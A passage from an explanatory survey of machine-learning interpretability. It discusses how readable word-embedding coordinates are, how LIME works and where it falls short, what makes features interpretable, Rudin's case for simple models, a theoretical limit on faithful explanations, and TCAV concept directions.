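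Subramanian and colleagues used this test to compare ordinary embeddings with sparse ones, in which most of a word's coordinates are zero. Murphy and colleagues had proposed sparse, non-negative embeddings in 2012, partly because people describe things by a few characteristic properties. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

SPINE, developed by Subramanian and colleagues, is an early sparse autoencoder. It turns each embedding of 300 numbers into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Training pushes most of these to zero while keeping enough information to reconstruct the original embedding. The researchers tested 300 coordinates from each set of embeddings. For each coordinate, they asked three online workers to choose one of five words and took the majority answer. A worker who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

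| Embeddings | Intruders found, starting from GloVe | Intruders found, starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| SPOWV, an earlier sparse method | 28.2% | 41.8% |
| SPINE | 68.4% | 74.8% |

On the original coordinates, people did only slightly better than guessing. SPINE's coordinates were much clearer and separated different senses of a word. For "remote", one of the strongest coordinates had top words such as "villages" and "huts", while another had "button", "click" and "keyboard".

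The comparison is somewhat biased towards SPINE, because Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automated measure of how well the words on a coordinate go together, but ran SPOWV with the settings its developers recommended. The difference in results is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

People who can't find the intruder may still think they see a theme. Three people picking at random would all choose the same word 4% of the time. On the original GloVe coordinates, all three agreed 22% of the time, although the majority answer was rarely the intruder. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) found the same with word2vec. Its three annotators agreed on the intruder in 9% of the tests and on a wrong word in 12%. A reader given an ordinary coordinate's top words could therefore invent a convincing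 label that doesn't fit the coordinate.

Making coordinates readable can also reduce accuracy. SPINE lowered the embeddings' correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 66.8% to 64.8% for GloVe and from 68.4% to 62.8% for word2vec. Results on text classification were mixed, with SPINE often doing better than the originals. With 2,000 or more coordinates, the themes became clearer but performance dropped severely. In the extreme case of one coordinate per word, anyone can read the coordinates, but they contain no information about how words are related.

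SPINE's coordinates describe a model that uses SPINE embeddings, so they don't directly explain an existing model that uses GloVe.

### Rotating towards readable axes

Since rotation doesn't change what a model computes, researchers can also look for a rotation that makes the coordinates easier to read. Applying the same rotation to an existing model's gradient gives scores along the new axes that add up to the same total as before.

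In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) used a technique from the design of psychological questionnaires to search for a rotation of word vectors that gives each word only a few large values. The top words on one of the original word2vec coordinates were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". After the rotation, the top words on one coordinate were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet". Scores on word similarity and analogies did not change.

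Park and colleagues measured this result with a distance ratio because they considered it impractical to recruit people for every condition, although the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it as validated on humans. They divided the intruder's average distance from the top words by the average distance among the top words, so a ratio of 1 means that the intruder is no further away than the others. The best rotation raised the ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 for word2vec, and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe.

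The ratio may not reflect what people would notice. SPOWV scored lower on it than the original embeddings, although the workers in the SPINE study found SPOWV's coordinates clearer. The two studies used different training texts and numbers of coordinates, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Zobnin proved that, on a different measure, rotation can't make the coordinates clearer on average. It can only make some clearer by making others less clear. His measure uses every word in the vocabulary, while Park and colleagues looked only at the top five words on each coordinate, where rotation can produce a real improvement.

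Musil and Mareček did use human annotators. They applied independent component analysis (ICA), which finds axes whose values are least like a bell curve, so most words lie near zero and a few lie far from it. They tested both ends of each of 512 axes. Annotators found 31% of the intruders for ordinary word2vec coordinates and 42% for the ICA axes.

Musil and Mareček put the highest achievable score at about 50%, because they expected only one end of each axis to have a theme. The real limit is nearer 60%, since people would also guess some of the intruders correctly at the other end. When the language model GPT-3.5 was tested instead of people, it identified about 28% of the intruders for word2vec, 46% for ICA and only 27% for the principal axes, so axes that are mathematically well defined aren't necessarily readable. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) also found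 ICA axes more coherent than principal axes, using an automated score.

*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) tested 200 coordinates with people and found that SPINE performed about as well as SINr-NR, a newer method with 4,708 coordinates. In *Word Equations* (2020), people found more intruders when they saw the coordinate's label as a hint (p = 0.040), which suggests that a coordinate's theme isn't always obvious from its top words.

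People did not have to predict a model's output from coordinate scores in any of these tests. The tests also covered only the most extreme words on each coordinate, but a prediction can depend on words with middling values. Even a coordinate with a clear theme may not be useful. For example, one of the ICA axes that Musil and Mareček found represented the surnames of famous people called David.

### A gradient that chemists could check

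Baehrens and colleagues studied chemical compounds using counts of named substructures as features, which let them check the gradients against known toxicology. Of the ten substructures known to cause mutations, only aromatic nitrosamine ranked low, at 81st out of 142.

Because this feature had a name, Baehrens and colleagues could look up which compounds contained it. Very few did, and the random split of the data had put too few of those in the training set. The gradients also suggested that a related substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, matters less in steroids than in many other compounds. The researchers had not seen this in the pharmaceutical literature, but a chemist could test it in a laboratory.

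The classifier did not depend on these names. It compared compounds only by the distances between their lists of counts, and rotating the lists (after the usual rescaling) would leave every distance unchanged. A model trained on the rotated data would therefore give each compound the same probability. But an entry in its gradient might correspond to 0.6 times the count of one substructure minus 0.8 times the count of another, which a chemist couldn't look up in a table of toxic groups.

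### Explaining with words and image patches

When the model's features mean nothing to the reader, an explanation can instead describe the input in parts that people recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues call this description an interpretable representation. For text, it is a list with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that has been removed. For images, it has one entry for each super-pixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike. A 1 leaves the patch as it is and a 0 turns it grey.

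To explain a model's output for the review "superb film", LIME starts with (1, 1), where each 1 marks a word that is present. Changing the first entry to 0 gives (0, 1), which LIME turns back into the text "film". The model converts this text into embeddings as usual and computes an output. LIME repeats this for many altered copies, then fits its short model to the results. The explanation is about whole words, although the model uses embeddings, and each altered copy is a text that someone could have written.

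Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test examples. A LIME explanation of one prediction exposed a fault. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This classifier used words as its features, but LIME could have given the same kind of explanation for one that used embeddings.

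Any interpretable representation leaves something out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. A list of which patches are present or absent cannot express that the colour of the whole image matters.

Suppose a model's score is the share of the image that is sepia, and a sepia image is divided into 50 equal patches. Greying out any patch lowers the score by 0.02, so every patch gets a weight of 0.02. These weights reproduce the model's output exactly for every altered copy, yet someone looking at the highlighted patches might conclude that the model had recognised an old car or a hat. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well an explanation fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user, but that measurement would reveal no problem here. A better representation would include an entry that switches the whole image between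 sepia and natural colours, but whoever designs the explanation would first have to suspect that colour matters.

Word lists have a similar limitation. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so a weight for each word can't show that the order matters.

The explanation also depends on how a program divides the image. Ribeiro and colleagues allow any standard algorithm, and different algorithms can draw different boundaries. Suppose a bird classifier's score rises by 0.6 if the whole beak is visible and by 0.2 if the branch is visible. If the beak and branch are in separate patches, those patches get weights of 0.6 and 0.2, so the beak ranks first.

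If another algorithm cuts the beak into three patches, the classifier recognises the beak only when all three are visible. A linear model fitted to all combinations of patches, with each combination counted equally, gives each beak patch a weight of 0.15. The branch still gets 0.2, so it now comes first, and an explanation limited to one patch would leave out the beak. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, so its numbers would differ, but they would still depend on the patch boundaries. If the patches are larger and the beak and branch share one, the reader can't tell which mattered.

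### Which features different readers need

Features with ordinary names can also confuse people. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, draw on their experience of building models for five fields, including child welfare and surgery. They distinguish several properties that people often lump together as "interpretable". A readable feature uses words its readers know. An understandable one refers to something in the real world that they can reason about, and a meaningful one has a connection with the outcome that they find plausible. A model-ready feature is in the form that the model uses. For a model that predicts a car's top speed, they classify some features as follows:

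| Feature | Readable | Understandable | Meaningful | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Normalised horsepower | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour is blue | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| x12 | No | No | No | Yes |

A coordinate of a word embedding is like a feature named only by a code, such as x12, that helps the model predict. Such features may be enough for developers, because they mainly want to know how the model works. People who make decisions with a model, or who are affected by its decisions, usually need features that describe the world.

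In the child welfare project, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. The model was linear and used more than 400 features, all hand-made and described in English. Even so, Zytek and colleagues found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not the model or the type of explanation. For example, one feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE", but the social workers preferred plain statements such as "the child has no siblings".

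Developers can fix part of the problem by reversing the steps that prepared the data for the model. If they have rescaled features by their standard deviations, Zytek and colleagues recommend showing the original units in explanations. A gradient needs the same conversion. If the standard deviation of income is €20,000 and the gradient is 0.5 per standard deviation, an extra €1,000 raises the probability of repayment by about 0.025. A borrower can understand this more easily than an effect per standard deviation.

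Yes-or-no features of a car, such as "colour is blue", have the same problem as embeddings, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, such as from 0 to 0.01, when the feature can only be 0 or 1. Zytek and colleagues suggest combining such features into a single category, colour. An explanation can then compare the model's outputs for a blue car and a red one.

Developers can also merge related features into a broader concept. In online education, for example, "participation" can cover both hours of video watched and homework attempts. This shortens the explanation, but readers can't check the value without knowing the formula. Zytek and colleagues therefore add two more properties. A feature is trackable if people can trace it back to the raw data, and simulatable if they can recalculate it. Doctors in the surgery project found some averages less useful than the original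 signals, such as the patient's full pulse record. A merged feature that suits a student may therefore frustrate a specialist who wants the measurements behind it.

These recommendations come from projects and user studies in particular fields, and they cover tabular data, not text or images. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 defined them or offered a way to measure them, and only one had measured the interpretability of features with users.

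Clear wording can't make every feature meaningful. One child welfare expert understood what it meant for both parents' birth dates to be missing, but noticed that the model treated this as significantly reducing a child's risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". If the developers had left the feature out of the explanation because it looked odd, readers wouldn't have known to question it.

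## Limiting the length of an explanation and what it costs

Any short explanation leaves something out. LIME keeps only a fixed number of words or image patches, which an algorithm chooses. The reader gets a short list, but it may fit the model poorly or change when LIME is run again.

### From a hundred words to K

Suppose a classifier decides whether an online post is about atheism or Christianity, and the post contains 100 words, all different. LIME explains the output in five steps.

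1. It alters the input. For each copy of the post, it picks at random how many words to keep and which ones, then deletes the rest.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probabilities. It needs nothing else from the model, so it works with any classifier.
3. It gives each copy a weight that depends on how close the copy is to the original post.
4. It selects K words using Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
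5. It fits a linear model again using only those K words, and the new weights are the explanation.

The weight in step 3 is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the post x and the copy z, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance. A copy that keeps 81 of the 100 words is then at a distance of 1 − √0.81 = 0.1, and one that keeps 25 is at a distance of 0.5. With σ = 0.25, their weights are 0.85 and 0.018, so the closer copy counts more than 40 times as much.

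Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here, f is the original model, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words the altered copy keeps. L measures how badly g approximates f on the altered copies. The penalty Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations however well they fit. Ω does not favor shorter explanations within that limit, so LIME will usually use all K words even when three would be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant within each experiment and left comparing different values to later work.

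Trying every set of words to find the best one isn't practical, because there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six words from 100. Lasso finds a good set quickly by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. LIME starts with λ so large that every weight is zero and lowers it until K words have nonzero weights.

Suppose three words would have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 without a penalty. If the words vary independently across the copies, Lasso reduces the size of each weight by the same amount and stops at zero. A reduction of 0.2 leaves 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which selects the first two words. These weights are now too small, so LIME discards them and refits the two words without the penalty, which restores 0.5 and 0.3.

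This takes longer than computing a gradient, which needs only one backward pass. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) in under three seconds on a laptop. For Inception, an image network from Google, each explanation took about ten minutes.

### How many explanations to read

To judge whether a model is reliable in general, a person has to look at more than one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore set a second limit, B, on the number of explanations a person is willing to read. They choose these explanations with submodular pick, a method that searches for a set covering the most important words without repetition.

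It scores each word by the square root of its total weight, ignoring signs, across all the explanations. The value of a set of explanations is the sum of the scores of the words that appear in it at least once. Suppose there are three explanations, in which every listed word has a weight of 1:

| Post | Words in the explanation | Value alone | Value added after post 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host, Re | 4.15 | – |
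| 2 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 3 | Posting, God | 2.73 | 1 |

"Posting" appears three times and scores √3 = 1.73, "Host" scores √2 = 1.41, and the other words score 1 each. If the reader has time for two explanations, the method picks post 1 and then post 3. Post 2 scores higher than post 3 on its own, but its words already appear in post 1.

Picking the best addition at each step guarantees a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum value, though not always the best set. Ribeiro and colleagues used the method only for text, because patches in different photographs have no shared identity that would let a program count them.

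### Tests with simulated users

To check whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted them so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. They then measured recall, the share of those words that appeared in an explanation of up to ten words. LIME's average recall was over 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews.

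The gradient method had low recall, but the experiment didn't compare short explanations with long ones. Ribeiro and colleagues took the gradient of Baehrens and colleagues' smooth model, which imitates the classifier across all inputs, and kept only the ten largest entries. They attribute the low recall to the difficulty of imitating a classifier with so many features. The result supports imitating a model locally, near one input, but it doesn't show how a person would cope with thousands of entries.

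LIME's recall is also not high on every kind of data. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on tabular data, using a version of LIME for numerical features. The explanations contained 88% of the features that a logistic regression used on a diabetes dataset, but only 52% on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who knows that a random quarter of the features are untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features from the input would change it. The simulated user saw only the explanation, removed the untrustworthy features from the explanation's linear model, and distrusted the prediction if the result changed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of trustworthy predictions the user accepted with the share of accepted predictions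 that were trustworthy. A perfect score is 100.

| Model and reviews | LIME | Gradient of the stand-in | Greedy removal | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, books | 96.6 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 14.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, books | 94.5 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 14.8 |
| Random forest, books | 96.2 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| Support vector machine, books | 96.7 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 14.7 |
| Logistic regression, DVDs | 96.6 | 87.0 | 52.4 | 14.2 |
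| Nearest neighbours, DVDs | 91.8 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 14.3 |
| Random forest, DVDs | 96.1 | 94.2 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine, DVDs | 95.6 | 87.3 | 55.1 | 14.4 |

LIME scored highest every time, but the shortened gradient came within two points of it on the random forests. The two columns on the right, for greedy removal and random selection, look worse partly because of how the test worked. Greedy removal deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. Neither method shows how much each feature contributed, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction whenever its explanation contained even one marked feature. Ten randomly chosen features avoid all the marked ones only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the user rejected nearly every prediction.

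The last simulation tested choosing between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words that were linked to the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the final test data. They trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user read B explanations from each forest, marked any artificial words, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. LIME worked better with submodular pick than with randomly picked explanations, especially when B was small. The gradient method did only slightly better than chance.

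The simulated users do arithmetic without mistakes and never get bored. The simulations therefore measure how much useful information an explanation contains, but not whether people can extract it.

### Tests with people

Ribeiro and colleagues gave people a similar choice between two classifiers for posts about Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the original posts, including their misleading headers. The other had learned from the posts after the researchers removed many words that wouldn't be useful elsewhere. Anyone relying on the usual test score would have picked the original classifier, which was more accurate on the newsgroup test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites about religion (57.3% against 69.0%).

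The participants, 100 in each condition, were recruited on Mechanical Turk. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw six explanations for each classifier, with up to six words in each, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Most chose correctly with every method, but they did better with LIME than with greedy removal, and better with submodular pick than with random examples.

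In the next experiment, participants tried to repair the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Ten people each read ten explanations of up to ten words, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each person without the words that person had deleted. Five more people then worked on each of those classifiers, and another five on each of the resulting ones, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the religion websites improved, although the participants never saw those pages. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes. People who saw explanations chosen by submodular pick deleted about 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for those who saw random ones.

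The faulty classifier in the wolf and husky experiment learned from 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with the patches LIME highlighted.

| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
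| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked.

The two text experiments in the LIME paper left out gradients. They also limited explanations to six or ten words in every condition, so the results don't show that a longer list would have made people do worse. A direct test would compare short and long explanations that are equally faithful to the same model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' comparison of two coefficients with eight comes closer to this than anything in the LIME paper.

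### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME makes randomly altered copies of its input, so running it twice on the same prediction can produce different lists of features. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise because copies far from the original input get little weight. Zhang, Song and colleagues tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) by running LIME 100 times on the same input and counting how often each feature appeared in the top three.

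One experiment used synthetic data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three to divide the data into six regions, and within each region a different rule based on three features determined the label. A random forest was trained on this data, and LIME was used to explain its prediction for one point from each region. The features LIME selected varied from run to run. In several regions, they were mostly the features that divide the data instead of those that determine the label within the region.

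When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the altered copies to a tenth for one of these points, LIME found the three local features much more often. So part of the problem was sampling from several regions at once. However, the study compares the explanations with the rules that produced the data, and the random forest may not have learned those rules exactly. A feature that looks like LIME's mistake could be one that the forest uses.

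The results were more consistent on real data. When LIME explained a classifier of messages about electronics and cryptography, it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run for one post. For another post, most of the words it chose were uninformative. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores, because they had no access to the real system. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race, age and the number of earlier offences. Consistency makes an explanation easier to rely on, but a method can consistently select the wrong features.

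The limit K makes small variations in the estimated weights more visible. Suppose the list has room for one more word, and the two candidates have true weights of 0.05 and 0.04. If the standard error of the difference between their estimated weights is 0.01, the word with the lower true weight will be chosen about 16% of the time. Making four times as many copies would halve the error and reduce this to about 2%. If the true weights are equal, each word will be chosen half the time, however many copies LIME makes. Without the limit, both words would always appear, and only their estimated weights would change slightly.

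Such ties are likely when features are correlated. "Posting" and "Host" often occur together, and a classifier may learn to use them about equally. If only "Posting" fits on the list, the reader can't tell that deleting "Host" would have the same effect. If someone removes "Posting" from the training data, the retrained classifier may rely on "Host" instead, which is one reason to repeat the cleaning over several rounds.

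LIME deletes the two words independently, so it can separate them when a classifier treats them differently. If it used only real posts, and each post contained both words or neither, it could not separate them, because Lasso's fit and penalty would be the same for weights of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0 and 0.4.

### When a straight line fits badly

Shortening a list of words makes it less faithful to the original model, even when that model is linear. If a score is the sum of 100 equally important words that vary independently, a model that uses any ten of them can reproduce only 10% of the variation in the score.

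A linear explanation can also fail with just two words. Suppose a film review contains the phrase "not bad", and the classifier gives these probabilities that the review is favourable:

| Words kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| not, bad | 1.0 |
| not | 0.5 |
| bad | 0.0 |
| neither | 0.5 |

If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a weight of 0.5 and "bad" a weight of 0. "Bad" still changes the probability in every case, raising it by 0.5 when "not" is present and lowering it by 0.5 when "not" is absent, but these effects cancel out in the fit. The linear model reproduces half of the variation in the classifier's output (an R² of 0.5, where 1 is a perfect fit).

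Gaudel and colleagues measured the R² of LIME's explanations for several real models. Even with the σ that gave the best average fit, the average R² for two image networks was between 0.50 and 0.58, with up to ten patches per explanation. For a residual network that classifies time series, the average was 0.44 on one dataset and 0.10 on another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse linear explanation may not be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear near the input.

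Gaudel and colleagues found that LIME can break down when σ is too small, even though a smaller σ should help because a curve looks straighter over a shorter distance. On a dataset about wines, LIME's explanation of a random forest's prediction looked sensible at the default σ of 0.75, but all the feature weights were zero at 0.1. This happens because LIME makes its altered copies before it weights them. If the nearest copy is at a distance of 0.5 and σ is 0.1, that copy's weight is e⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000000001. Only the original input still counts, and a constant fits a single point perfectly, so every feature gets a weight of zero. A reader would see the same row of zeros that Ribeiro and colleagues objected to in the gradients of confident models.

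Zhang and colleagues avoided this failure because they narrowed the range from which they drew the copies. Gaudel and colleagues' method, s-LIME, also does this. It darkens each patch of an image slightly instead of removing it, and it adds a little noise to the numbers in a table. All the copies then count equally. With the best σ for each method, the average R² rose from 0.55 to 0.84 for one of the image networks and from 0.10 to 0.73 for the time-series network, although part of this improvement may come from the explanation only having to imitate the model over smaller changes. The fit was no better for the other image network, which was tested on handwritten digits, and s-LIME can't explain text because a word can't be partly removed.

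The best distance also varies from input to input. For three inputs to the same residual network, the best values of σ were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. Using one setting for every prediction will give good explanations for some and poor ones for others.

### How close LIME is to a gradient

As s-LIME's changes become smaller, its explanation turns back into a gradient. Gaudel and colleagues show that without the limit K, its weights approach the rates at which the output changes as each patch goes from slightly darkened to its original brightness. By the chain rule, the rate for one patch is

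Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, summing over the pixels i in the patch

where xᵢ is the pixel's value and black is 0. This is the gradient times the input, added up over the patch. An image with 50,176 pixels and 50 patches would have 50 such scores, so most of the shortening comes from dividing the image into patches, before K plays any part.

The scores also have the gradient's weaknesses, such as all being zero in a saturated region. A random forest's output changes only in steps, so s-LIME gives every feature a weight of zero when its changes to the input are too small to cross a step. Gaudel and colleagues call such weights mathematically consistent but useless, and recommend a wider range for these models.

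LIME has a similar connection with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simplified LIME for continuous features. It adds normally distributed noise to the input, gives every copy equal weight and fits an ordinary linear model with no limit on its length. With unlimited copies and the same noise, they proved, the fitted weights equal SmoothGrad's explanation:

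SmoothGrad(x) = simplified LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

In this formula, a is a noisy copy of the input, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) measures how each feature varies with the output. With one feature, the right-hand side is the slope of a regression line, the covariance divided by the variance. Stein's lemma shows that this slope equals the average gradient when the noise is normally distributed.

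The function f(x) = min(1, x) is flat at x = 1.5, so its plain gradient there is zero. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to x, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. The average gradient is therefore about 0.16, and a line fitted to many noisy copies has the same slope. Either method can show that x matters, as long as some copies fall below 1.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, with enough copies, neighbouring inputs get similar explanations. The difference between two explanations is at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where G is the largest gradient of the model and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ halves this bound, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood. Their bounds on the number of copies needed to approximate the exact answer grow roughly in proportion to the number of features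 for the simplified LIME, but only with the logarithm of that number for SmoothGrad. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than these bounds, and SmoothGrad still needed fewer than LIME.

The theorem doesn't apply to the version of LIME that people usually see. To prove it, Agarwal and colleagues left out the limit K, the weighting by distance and the conversion of numbers into ranges, and they used continuous features instead of words that are present or absent. Much of what remains is an estimate of an average gradient. The parts they removed include those that make an explanation readable, but summing a gradient's scores over patches and showing the ten largest would make it readable too. LIME's other advantage is that it needs only the model's outputs, so it can explain models that have no useful gradient.

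### Models that are simple from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining complicated ones. An explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would make that model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person relying on it may not know which. She also disputed that simple models must be less accurate, especially for tabular data with meaningful features.

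The lender's classifier illustrates her point. Its two weights are the model, so no separate explanation can fit badly or change from run to run. In the COMPAS example, the model imitating the risk scores used only twelve columns of data, so it would make sense to try a short model before explaining a long one.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already replied to a version of this argument in 2016. They accept that interpretable models suit some fields, such as medicine, but point out that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Suppose such a model uses ten words, each of which appears independently in 5% of reviews. About 60% of reviews would contain none of these words, and the model would give them all the same score. LIME's explanations are equally short, but each one can use different words, so the original model can still use thousands of words.

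The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A bank with twenty well-understood columns can train a short model and check whether it loses accuracy. A company that classifies reviews or photographs usually can't, because each input means too little on its own. Even where a simple model works, people may not use it well, as the experiments on apartment prices showed.

### A limit on complete explanations

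Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask whether any explanation could be both short and completely faithful. They prove that four things can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI performs it well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and it describes the AI's behaviour completely. For an input x and an output y, their inequality is

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

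Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives to output y, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. The explanation e has |e| characters, each taking at most L bits to store. C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y given x. The constant c doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The inequality is based on compression. If an explanation lets a computer work out the AI's probabilities, the computer can use them to encode y in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and this code together are enough to reconstruct y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The term with the factor of 2 accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

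Under the theorem's strict definition, an explanation is faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. A language model's weights and code together meet this standard. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model, with seven billion parameters of eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, and that a person reading day and night at about four billion bits a year would need about 14 years to read it.

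For a yes-or-no decision, however, the inequality rules out almost nothing. A very short program can print "yes" or "no", so C(y|x) is at most a small constant. The applicant whose logit was 10 could receive the explanation "1/(1 + e^(−10))". This short expression determines her probability of repayment exactly, so it is completely faithful by the theorem's definition, but it doesn't mention her income or debts. The definition covers the model's output for a single input, whereas a borrower wants to know how the output would change if her circumstances did.

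The limit matters more for long outputs. Suppose a chatbot writes a 1,000-character answer to which it gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and no program shorter than 3,000 bits could produce that answer from the question. Ignoring the constant, a complete explanation must then contain at least about 1,980 bits, which is a short paragraph of about 280 characters at seven bits each. A program can always produce an answer by storing it in full, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. The shortest complete explanation could still be far longer than this minimum, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

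Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. LIME already does this, so the theorem doesn't restrict it. They leave to future work how much faithfulness an explanation of a given length must lose, which anyone choosing K would need to know. They also point out that the complexity of a real task is practically impossible to calculate, and they describe the claim that good text generation needs large models as a hypothesis based on experience. If someone found a short program that generated text equally well, the task would not have been complex in their sense, and the theorem would be no obstacle to the kind of model Rudin recommends.

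## Giving a model's internal features names people understand

A short list of words or image patches describes parts of the input, but a reader may want to know about something no single patch contains, such as whether stripes led a network to answer "zebra". The network may represent stripes in its activations, the numbers its hidden units compute. A single activation usually means no more to people than a coordinate of a word embedding, so researchers look for combinations of activations that match an idea people already have.

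### A concept direction learned from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To test whether stripes matter, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept direction. The score for one photograph is the gradient taken along that direction:

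S = ∇h(a) · v

Here, a is the list of activations for the photograph, h computes the zebra logit from them, and v is the concept direction, scaled to a length of 1. If the layer has two units, the gradient is (3, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then the score is S = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. Moving the activations by 0.01 towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by about 0.01. The reader gets one named number instead of one for every unit. The score uses the logit, so it doesn't shrink when the softmax is saturated, but it is still zero if h is flat around a.

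Kim and colleagues describe a whole class by the share of its images for which S is positive. If 90 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.9. An S of 0.001 counts as much as an S of 10, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that stripes account for 90% of the decision.

Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, the concept of dots had seemed important for recognising zebras, but it failed this test.

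The method pointed to a specific fault in a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease had a fairly high score for the mild grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight for mild cases.

Kim and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with captions written in them, then tested each network without captions to estimate whether it used the image or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. Fifty people who saw saliency maps from the same networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These people didn't see the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people understand them.

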